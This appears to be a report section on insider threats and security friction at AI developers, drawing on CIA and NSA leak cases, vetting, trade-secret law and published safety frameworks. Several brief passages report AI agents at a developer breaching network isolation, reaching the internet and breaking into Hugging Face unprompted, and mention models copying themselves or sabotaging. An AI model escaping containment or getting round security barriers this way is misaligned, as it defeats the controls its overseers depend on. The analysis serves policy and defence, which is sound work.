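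Internal assistants can also create new copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about coding assistants that can search the whole codebase. Such an assistant could show an engineer part of a project that the company had kept from her, and she might save the answer in her notes without realizing it was restricted. The simplest fix is for the assistant to search with the engineer's own permissions, so that it finds only what she could open herself.

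### Fewer reasons to make a copy

If Pho told the truth about his motives, he took files home because he had no permitted way to work on them there. The NSA could hardly have let him work on Top Secret material from home. An AI company can remove the need for private copies by letting staff edit code remotely on a machine in the data center, with their laptops showing only the screen. An employee could still photograph the screen or remember what was on it, so this protects a large body of code much better than a short idea.

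Old copies are harder to deal with because the company does not know where they are. Pho and Martin could not easily have confessed after the first year, since each had already committed a serious crime and every year made it worse. A company has more freedom to ask staff to report copies on their own devices, help erase them, and promise not to punish anyone who comes forward promptly. This would not have stopped Ding, and a thief would keep quiet, but it would reduce the number of forgotten copies, which matters if a hundred people have one.

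## Researchers' resistance to security measures

If a company moves its code to remote machines and blocks personal accounts on its laptops, its staff lose the easiest ways to copy the code for themselves. They also lose a little time every day, although hardly any of them would steal anything. This loss of time and convenience is called security friction. A common explanation for weak security at AI developers is that researchers won't put up with much friction.

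Explaining weak security by researchers' resistance conflates dislike of inconvenience, a real loss of output, and managers choosing speed over security. An engineer may hate an extra login that takes her ten seconds. A rule that turns a one-hour experiment into a one-day experiment reduces her output, whether she minds or not. Managers may also leave a system unprotected without any engineer having complained. Better software can fix an irritating login, but it can't help if managers have decided to postpone security.

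### What the task force blamed

The CIA's task force attributed the lax security on DevLAN to a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security." Its several narrower findings fit different parts of the explanation.

| Finding | What it mostly reflects | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The culture favored creativity and collaboration | Possibly all three | Easy sharing is pleasant and also productive, and the task force did not separate the two |
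| Units ran "shadow IT," systems outside the control of the central IT department, citing the need for speed | Managers choosing speed | The task force accepted that these systems often served a valid purpose, so the central rules may have cost real output |
| The agency was slow to extend monitoring, because of "resource choices and cultural resistance" | Managers' choices, and dislike of being watched | Some objections may have been about privacy |
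| No single officer could make sure that systems were secure | A gap in authority | The gap may have mattered only because managers already preferred speed |

The finding about monitoring is the best evidence of resistance among staff, but it doesn't suggest that security slowed them down, because recording what people do on a system takes almost none of their time. Anyone who resisted it was probably objecting to being watched, or to the money and effort needed to install it. Privacy is a serious objection. The US government's standard catalog of security controls warns that using personnel records to look for insider threats could raise significant privacy concerns.

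Most of the other findings concern managers. The task force wrote that the hacking center had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems "in a press to meet growing and critical mission needs." It also said the agency had known from breaches elsewhere in the government which safeguards it needed. It added that most of the center's managers in 2017 had arrived after the theft and that blaming them would be unfair.

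Krebs on Security (2020), a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the findings could describe a breach at an ordinary company if a few words were changed. If so, AI developers probably have the same problem to some degree. But a weakness that common is poor evidence that AI researchers are unusually resistant to security. That claim usually rests on three premises: researchers need wide access, delays put developers behind their competitors, and leaders therefore give in when researchers object.

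### How much access research needs

Researchers need much less access to weights than to each other's ideas. As RAND argued, most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full set of weights, so a company can restrict access to the weights without stopping much work. Restricting access to ideas would disrupt more work, because a researcher often can't tell in advance which of her colleagues' results will help her.

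Thiergart made this case in her 2025 talk, arguing that the extreme compartmentation typical of secret government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" and that AI companies had to keep innovating at a competitive pace. She gave no figures. Unlike the companies she had in mind, the CIA had suffered a theft. After assessing the damage, its task force recommended nearly the opposite approach for hacking tools: splitting up "knowledge, tools, and people" and enforcing a strict need to know.

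Some arithmetic shows why both positions are reasonable. In a group of *n* researchers, the number of pairs who could share an idea is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Two hundred researchers can form 19,900 pairs. If the company divides them into ten separate projects of 20, each project has 190 pairs, for a total of 1,900. A thief in one project can then reach only about a tenth of the company's methods, but the company has also cut off more than nine-tenths of the possible conversations. Many of those conversations would never have happened or would have been useless, so the loss of output is surely smaller than that, though nobody knows by how much.

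SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI used a practice called "tenting" for o1, a model it developed in 2024. Only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team. The company also blocked internet connections from internal systems by default, isolated some systems from outside networks completely, and required fingerprint scans to enter sensitive labs.

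One person told the Financial Times that OpenAI's rules became so tight that "you either had everything or nothing." Teams found it harder to work together, and development slowed. The same person said that OpenAI later began giving more people access to only what they needed. This supports Thiergart on the drawbacks of crude compartmentation, but it also suggests that a company can reduce them by drawing the boundaries more carefully. However, this is only one person's account, and it doesn't include any measure of how much the work slowed or recovered.

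The reported rules also do not show how secure the systems became. A year later, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from a research environment that was supposed to have no access to it.

### Competition and delay

Competition can also push a company to strengthen its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 but sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers. Separating projects inside OpenAI would not prevent this, because anyone with an account can collect answers, but the episode seems to have persuaded the company that its rivals would take whatever they could.

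The events of 2026 are a better test of whether a leading developer can accept delay. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and reviewed each type of work before letting it restart. For two weeks, it also paused training its latest models meant for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets scores for the results. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research."

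OpenAI paused for two weeks and remained one of the leading developers, which is evidence against a strict version of the premise, that no company in this race could pause that long without losing its position. Two weeks is also short compared with the gap of several months between open and closed models.

But OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, and that OpenAI would not charge customers for the extra cost of its monitoring. A company in this position loses time and money to security while its rivals keep working. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to build tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries. A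 company that felt no pressure from competitors would have little use for such tools.

### When leaders choose security

OpenAI's leaders had promised to pause if a model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and they had evidence that a model called Astra might have reached it. Forlini reports that this was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, although the incident had made them more urgent. Even so, OpenAI, like the CIA, made its largest changes after a public failure.

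Anthropic is a partial counterexample. In May 2025, it applied its stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model needed it, and without a theft forcing the decision. The standard included more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or closely related roles, just within the 5% to 10% it had expected to need. However, its leaders put off the defense against insiders with access to the weights.

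The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments. Their leaders may prefer speed, but the companies could also lack staff or money. Gekker and colleagues found that cost and limited organizational capacity can delay or prevent security measures even when the technical fixes exist.

The premise that leaders give way is therefore too broad. It is more useful to ask who at a particular company can stop work on security grounds. The CIA's task force concluded that nobody had been accountable because nobody had that power. OpenAI hired a chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board, but their titles don't show who would win an argument with the head of research over a training run. The company's newer rule that staff should pause work when they can't quickly dismiss a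 serious alert is more informative, because someone outside the company could check whether staff have ever paused work for this reason.

### The missing measurements

No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how much a security control reduces research output. The closest figures measure other things.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it watches. This does not mean a 20% loss of research. If, for illustration, those runs used 40% of the company's computing, the monitoring would take 8% of the total. The company could buy more chips to make up for it, and most researchers would not notice any change in their working day. The estimate is also for monitoring AI models, so it is little help in judging the burden of controls on people.

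Experts consulted by Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in at between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate does not include the cost of preventing such a breach. Anthropic wrote that its stricter code reviews had not significantly reduced "engineering velocity," partly because Claude helped to review routine changes. It published no numbers to support this, and a company has an interest in believing that its rules cause little disruption.

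A developer could fairly easily measure how much a new control hinders research by introducing it to one team at a time in random order, then comparing how many experiments each team finished before and after. Random order matters because managers might otherwise start with the teams that the control would hinder least. This method would work well for a slow approval process but badly for compartmentation, since counting experiments would miss the ideas lost because researchers never met.

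Thiergart's "prohibitive" and Anthropic's "not significant" are both judgments, since neither is based on measurements. The reported slowdown at OpenAI gives some support to Thiergart's, and Anthropic's is plausible because its security measure affects a narrower part of the work.

### Comparing the measures

The cost of a control depends heavily on how many people encounter it. For a measure that takes time at each use, the yearly cost in hours is

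*N* · *f* · *t*,

where *N* is the number of people affected, *f* is how often each of them encounters the measure in a year, and *t* is the time it takes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. If 100 of them each request access to weights 100 times a year, and each request takes 15 minutes of the requester's and approver's time combined, the total is 2,500 hours, or about 0.1% of the researchers' time. If a remote workspace delays all 1,000 researchers by five minutes a day for 250 working days, the total is about 20,800 hours, or 1%. The delay uses eight times as much time as the approval process, even though the approval process sounds much more intrusive.

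| Measure | Who bears the cost | When they notice it | What it protects best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access to weights | The few who need the files, and their approvers | At each request | Weights, against one person acting alone |
| Remote-only workspaces | Everyone who writes code | All day, as a slight delay | Large bodies of code |
| Limits on outgoing data | Mainly engineers who move large files | Seldom | Weights |
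| Separate projects | Everyone, including people who never learn what they missed | Often not at all | Research methods |
| No live coding near the weights | People who fine-tune models or study their inner workings | At every change to a program | Weights, against an insider's own code |

Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data seem to offer the most protection for weights relative to the burden on researchers, because few would encounter either one often. Neither does much to protect research methods. The measure that protects methods best also burdens researchers the most, and that burden is the hardest to estimate. It therefore makes sense for a company to ask its staff to tolerate that measure and to keep everything else as convenient as it can.

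The last measure in the table comes from the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first draft appeared in March 2026 with Thiergart as lead author. Its task force wanted to reach the highest level of security while respecting "the need to maintain speed of innovation." The standard therefore places the strictest rules around the weights and allows more freedom elsewhere. Systems that use the weights directly sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves," where only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run. Outside the enclaves, but still on a closed network, researchers can test new code that has not passed full human review, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments.

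Most researchers might tolerate this, but those who study a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights. A researcher who now tries twenty small changes to her program in an afternoon would have to get each one tested and signed, or submit them in a batch. The standard would probably reduce her output more than any other measure in the table.

The buildings would be unpleasant to work in too. Anyone using the closed network would have to work in a hardened room with no wireless devices and, except where safety codes require them, no windows. At least two authorized people would have to be present at all times, and nobody could connect from home. The standard does allow offices far from the data center, including in San Francisco, so engineers would not have to move to the desert, which Thiergart worried they would refuse to do.

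The draft would require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical drives, and it concedes that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It asks for evidence that would change its requirements. The task force does not expect companies to accept all this now, but it wants them to prepare so that they could switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to. That postpones most of the friction, but it also means that nobody will learn how researchers react until the company needs them to comply quickly.

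The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is less optimistic about combining security with productivity. It says this requires "unprecedented coordination" among AI companies, cloud providers and governments, and that on the current path AI systems will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches the top security level.

### Whether friction breeds workarounds

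Security specialists often warn that people evade rules that get in their way. Nghia Pho seems to be an example, because he said he took NSA files home to get more work done.

But Pho knew he was breaking the rules, and prosecutors doubted his explanation. Thousands of other people worked under similar rules, and although some of them may have taken files home too, the rules alone can't explain why he did. Friction explains the other cases even less well. Nobody has linked Martin's hoarding to a rule that slowed him down, and Schulte stole from a network with unusually little friction.

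The evidence is stronger for workarounds that were not thefts. Schulte's colleagues shared the server's root password, and they set passwords on many test machines only because the software required them, which met the requirement but defeated its purpose. On a larger scale, units that found the central IT rules too slow built systems outside them with managers' approval, a practice known as shadow IT. Schulte took the files from one of those systems.

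A commenter on the Krebs article gave a smaller example. Many government email systems, he wrote, disable links so that people will stop and check them, but people just copy and paste the addresses, faster than before, because the rule has already wasted their time. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this one is believable because nearly all the links are safe, so a person who checks every one gains almost nothing.

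Inconvenient security measures therefore seem more likely to lead staff to create weaknesses than to steal. An engineer who shares a password to avoid a delay means her employer no harm, but someone else can use that password later. This is a reason to make secure ways of working fast, but not to drop a rule whenever someone breaks it.

Companies can also let engineers with urgent problems request exceptions to a rule, then record each exception and set a date for it to end. Anthropic has said it is working to track more closely whether staff close such exceptions on time. A long list of exceptions shows which rules people can't work under. The CIA's task force wanted the agency to learn to distinguish "smart risks" from shortcuts and waivers that create needless ones, which it could not have done for workarounds it had never recorded.

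### Orders, resignations and the cost of a loss

The CIA could order its developers to accept monitoring, and anyone who refused would have risked losing their access to secret work. They would also have had few other places to write hacking tools legally. Yet this power made little difference because managers did not want to use it, and the agency had let its units decide how, or whether, to police themselves.

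An AI company has less power over its staff than the CIA or NSA, because a researcher who finds the rules unbearable can join a rival. The company would lose her labor and some of its secrets, since she remembers how its training methods work. Controls strict enough to drive people out could therefore cause the kind of leak they are meant to prevent. It is unclear how often this happens. SiliconANGLE reports slower work at OpenAI after the rules tightened but mentions no resignations.

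The threat to leave is weaker if every leading developer tightens its rules at about the same time. Shared standards could help them do so. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* had contributions from security staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though it states that contributing does not imply endorsement. A researcher might still prefer a start-up with no rules, but she would probably have far less computing power there.

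AI agents may also change how much researchers resist security measures. If agents run most of the experiments, researchers might spend less time waiting and be less likely to resign over delays. The delays would still slow the company's work, and agents can get around security measures too, as OpenAI's agents have already done with one barrier without being told to.

A company does have one incentive that may be stronger than the CIA's, because the weights are its own commercial asset. If a control reduces research output by a fraction *s*, the company spends *R* a year on research, and the control lowers the yearly chance of a theft by Δ*p*, then the control pays for itself when

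*s* · *R* < Δ*p* · *V*,

where *V* is what a theft would cost the company. With *R* at $10 billion and *s* at 1%, the control costs $100 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the control has to lower the chance of one by at least two percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative, and as nobody has measured *s*, a real company would have to guess at it.

The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If the stolen model would also do $15 billion of damage to others, for example by helping criminals break into hospitals, then a control that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth $200 million to society but only $50 million to the company. The company would reject it as too expensive. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially, which would let a government pay part of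 the cost. Public money would help pay for chips and buildings, but it would not give researchers back the time they lose.

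## Vetting, criminal law and security commitments

A company that wants to spare its researchers some of this friction can try to hire people who won't steal, and rely on the law to deter anyone it misjudges. The CIA and the NSA did both. They investigated Schulte, Martin and Pho before trusting them with secrets, and each man risked years in prison. AI companies usually vet their staff far less, and the criminal laws protecting their secrets are weaker. Some argue that AI companies must therefore be more exposed than the agencies, which lost their hacking tools despite these safeguards.

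*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Vetting and prison sentences mostly affect motive, while access limits and monitoring affect opportunity. On DevLAN, the CIA relied on its staff's motives and neglected opportunity, even though the network was formally certified. Schulte's theft is therefore good evidence that clearances and penalties don't make up for weak technical controls. He faced so few strong controls that the theft isn't evidence that they fail.

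Some arithmetic shows where the argument holds. If *N* people have access, a share *m* of them try to steal each year, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the expected number of thefts a year is

*N* · *m* · *s*.

Suppose one in 10,000 cleared employees attempts a theft each year, and nine in ten attempts succeed on a network like DevLAN. An agency with 10,000 cleared employees would then expect 0.9 thefts a year. If uncleared employees try five times as often, a company of the same size would expect 4.5 thefts a year with controls like DevLAN's, but 0.5 with strong controls that stop nine attempts in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company with unvetted staff is worse off than the CIA only if its technical controls are also poor.

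The three cases do not show that vetting is useless. Court records include insiders who passed the checks, but not the applicants the agencies turned away or the people who never applied because they expected to fail.

The same caution applies to long prison sentences, which may have deterred people who would otherwise have stolen material. But a person who expects never to be caught has little reason to care whether the sentence is one year or forty. Martin took material home for nearly two decades before the FBI searched his property, so he would have had reason to think the risk was small. Monitoring makes penalties a stronger deterrent because it raises the chance of being caught.

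### Warning signs in separate offices

The CIA's task force admitted that the agency had failed to recognize warning signs about a person or persons with access to secrets, or to act on them in a coordinated way. It said "seams in communication" between the medical office, human resources, security, counterintelligence and line managers had "sometimes" kept the agency from putting together what each knew. A later passage adds the general counsel's office.

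The public version of the report does not identify the warning signs. Schulte's managers did know about those that came out at his trials: he had quarreled with a colleague and restored his own access rights. In that case, the problem was more an incomplete response than a lack of information. Other offices may have known things that never came out in court.

Combining weak signs can still help a great deal. Suppose one of a company's 5,000 employees plans to steal. Three offices each look for a different sign, and each sign appears in half of thieves and 5% of innocent people, independently of the others.

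| When the company opens an inquiry | Innocent people it investigates | Chance that it investigates the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | About 713 | 87.5% |
| At least two signs | About 36 | 50% |
| All three signs | Fewer than 1 | 12.5% |

An office that knows about only one sign must either investigate hundreds of innocent people or do nothing. If the offices share what they know, the company can investigate 37 people with an even chance of including the thief, though nearly all of the 37 would still be innocent. Real signs are correlated, since a divorce or a debt can cause several at once, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

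### What a company may lawfully combine

An American company can generally lawfully combine its own access logs, badge records, performance reviews and managers' reports, especially if it has told employees that it monitors its systems. It probably could not add medical information, because the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep that in separate, confidential files, with narrow exceptions. The company needs written permission to buy a background report from an outside firm, and federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests. European privacy law is stricter and would require the company to justify the monitoring as necessary and proportionate.

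People who apply for clearances give up some of this protection. They authorize investigators to collect records that an ordinary employer could not demand, and they accept continuing checks as a condition of the job.

Discrimination law also limits vetting. A company can ask about an employee's undisclosed job with a foreign competitor, but it can't treat everyone born in one country as a suspect. It also has to be careful about treating complaints as warning signs. Schulte had complained about his workplace, but so do people who report real safety problems, and a file that counts every complaint as a warning sign could be used to silence them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some of these people from retaliation.

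The safest course is to start with security records and use personal information only when something in those records justifies it. For example, if an employee restores access rights that her manager removed, someone should talk to her about it whether or not she is unhappy.

### Keeping secrets and stealing them

Martin faced 20 counts. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019), he pleaded guilty to one, willful retention of national defense information, and the court dismissed the other 19 at the government's request. Pho pleaded guilty to the same kind of offense. Prosecutors had to show that each man knowingly kept material he had no right to keep, but not that he gave it to anyone or meant to.

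A private company's model weights and training code ordinarily fall outside that law. If an employee takes them, prosecutors are more likely to use the federal law on trade-secret theft, as they did against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took internal documents. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported when he was arrested that each count carries up to 10 years in prison.

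| What prosecutors must prove | Retention of national defense information | Theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The material | It relates to the national defense | It is valuable because it is secret, and its owner took reasonable steps to protect it |
| The act | The person kept it without authority | The person took, copied, sent or received it without authority |
| The intent | The person kept it willfully | The person meant it to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and meant or knew that this would injure the owner |

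The trade-secret law also doesn't require proof that the thief passed anything on, since copying can be enough. Economic espionage, the more serious offense in the same law, requires further proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Ding's espionage convictions failed on that requirement.

An AI researcher who took training code home to get more work done for her employer, the motive Pho claimed, would probably not be guilty of trade-secret theft. A hoarder like Martin would also be hard to convict, because he may not have meant the files to benefit anyone. An employee who posted weights online out of anger, as Schulte did with the CIA's tools, would clearly mean to injure the company, but prosecutors would still have to prove that he meant someone else to profit. They could argue that a free copy of a valuable model economically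 benefits whoever downloads it, but a defense lawyer could reply that the employee wanted only revenge.

The law is therefore much better suited to an employee who takes files to a competitor or a start-up than to one who carelessly keeps a copy. If the company finds out about the copy, it can still fire the employee, sue her for breach of contract or demand its files back, but none of these threatens her with prison.

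Weak security can also make a theft harder to prosecute. DevLAN's contents remained legally secret despite its lax controls, but a company that lets everyone share one password may struggle to prove that it took reasonable steps to protect its weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to open a file does not exceed authorized access under federal anti-hacking law by using it for a forbidden purpose. If a researcher's account can open every checkpoint, prosecutors may be unable to charge her under that law for copying them. Narrower permissions would make the theft harder to commit and easier to prosecute.

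### Clearances for a private workforce

Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. A government clearance investigation also examines a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. It can include a polygraph test, and lying during the investigation can be a crime.

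An AI company could not simply require clearances for everyone who works near its weights. The government grants full clearances almost exclusively to US citizens, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. A clearance also normally requires a government sponsor and a need to see classified information, which most AI research doesn't involve. The investigation can take many months. If a company hired 600 people a year into sensitive jobs and each waited eight months, about 400 would be waiting at any time, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to give them access anyway.

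In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance. Companies would repeat the checks periodically, or when an employee gained more access. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth among their AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but did not rank them in the top ten for importance.

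Partial checks would work better against false identities than against hidden ties to foreign intelligence. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote technology jobs at American companies, and a stricter identity check could catch them before they start work. A search for ties to foreign intelligence works only if some agency already has a record of the tie, and it may reveal less about a person who has lived mostly abroad.

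The known cases support repeating checks after hiring. Schulte had worked in the CIA's hacking center for about four years when he stole the files, and Pho began taking material home about four years after he joined his NSA unit. Martin's admitted thefts began several years into his career as a contractor. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he started copying. A check at hiring might have found a troubling trait in any of them, but it could not have found later conduct. Repeated checks are not enough on their own, since intelligence agencies already review cleared staff periodically.

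Gekker and colleagues cite Ding as a man convicted of stealing for China's benefit, but those convictions no longer stand. Their proposal leaves legal questions open, including which companies the government would select, how it would enforce the rules, and what a company could share with an agency. They warn that excessive vetting could slow research and put off talented applicants. These effects would be greatest at companies that depend on researchers from abroad. A citizenship requirement would not have kept out any of the three men at the agencies.

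### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in the company's offices. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and the company dismissed him on the day of his arrest (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027 (凤凰网, 2026, *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*). All claims about his conduct below are allegations.

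OpenAI found the device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how investigators traced it. The room had no camera, but footage from nearby showed Alfozan close to the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He had also used a workplace tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI installed a camera, which recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television. A second recorder later turned up in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification.

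OpenAI used its own models to study the device and find out where it came from. None of the evidence in this account required medical or personnel files. The company combined camera footage with records from a workplace tool, which an employer can usually do lawfully, but it apparently did so only after it found the device. Neither the complaint nor the company's statement, as ABC News reports them, explains why anyone looked behind the television, so the discovery may have been partly luck.

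The case has weakened as evidence of espionage. Prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had been in contact with Saudi officials and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). They have not alleged that any government directed him. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

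Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him a reason to flee (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

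The charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone discussed a trade secret in the room, or that Alfozan meant to benefit a competitor or a state. This let them act nine days after the company found the device, without first working out what it had recorded. They would not have this faster route against an employee who quietly copied a file he was allowed to open.

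*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers think the case shows a need for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. The allegation supports that view only in part, because Alfozan had no permission to be in the room. Limits on access to checkpoints would not have protected a conversation there. A locked door, a camera and disabled USB ports would have been more useful.

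### Which insiders the developers undertake to stop

Leading AI developers promise in their published safety frameworks to strengthen safeguards as their models become more dangerous. The wording on insiders differs a good deal between frameworks.

Anthropic's commitment is the most candid. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company still excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its AI Safety Level 3 standard. It said that defending against them required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved." Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's 2025 definition was much broader and covered anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. If that definition still applied, Anthropic was committing to stop an ordinary employee without such access,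 but not an angry administrator working alone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This wording covers any malicious actor, but it doesn't state how much access or skill an insider could have before the safeguards failed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI promises to stop someone like Schulte or only a less privileged employee.

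Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 describes safeguards for important internal uses of a model that might undermine human control. The passage that Delaney and colleagues cite treats the model itself as the danger inside the company. Some of these measures, such as restricted permissions and logging, would also hinder a human thief, but stopping a model from copying itself is a different task from stopping an administrator who has a legitimate reason to open the file.

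Anthropic's admission is more useful than a broad promise, because customers and governments can see the gap and ask when the company will close it. It may also make Anthropic look worse than competitors with the same gap. Delaney and colleagues write that leading developers have acknowledged this gap, but they cite only Anthropic's admission.

### What laws and agreements require

Three sets of rules bear on insiders or weights, and they differ in how much they leave to the companies.

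| Rules | Whom they bind | What they ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York | Developers of the most advanced models | A published safety plan that the developer follows | No minimum standard for the plan |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | Protection against insider threats, and a description of security measures for regulators | Others can show in another way that they obey the EU's AI Act |
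| The American industry accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. Both state laws also require them to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But since the laws set no minimum, a developer could openly exclude sophisticated insiders from its plan, follow the plan exactly, and comply, much as DevLAN met its requirements.

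California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft by a foreign state might therefore have no duty under that provision to report it to California if no one had been hurt.

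The EU code is more demanding. Signatories promise to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves or commit sabotage. The measures it lists include background checks on staff who can access unreleased weights, but it does not require anything like a government clearance. It sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious security breach such as stolen weights.

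The White House events of September 29, 2026 added little that a court could enforce. President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*) with "Super Intelligence" as the government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a separate accord with six companies as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory could treat the protection of weights as one of its internal controls, which an auditor could then test, but self-policing also left DevLAN unmonitored.

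To make the existing reports more useful, Delaney and colleagues propose that each developer tell regulators how many employees and contractors can query its internal models, fine-tune them or open the weights, including those of capable models it has retired. The developer would also describe its background checks for high-risk jobs, list security violations whether or not anyone meant harm, and test its defenses against an insider helped by a foreign state. The details would go in a confidential annex because they could help a thief.

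Such counts would show a regulator whether 20 or 2,000 people can open the weights, and whether that number grew after the company promised to reduce it. They would not prove that the weights are safe, and the regulator would still need staff who understand the answers and are willing to ask why an administrator's access falls outside the plan.
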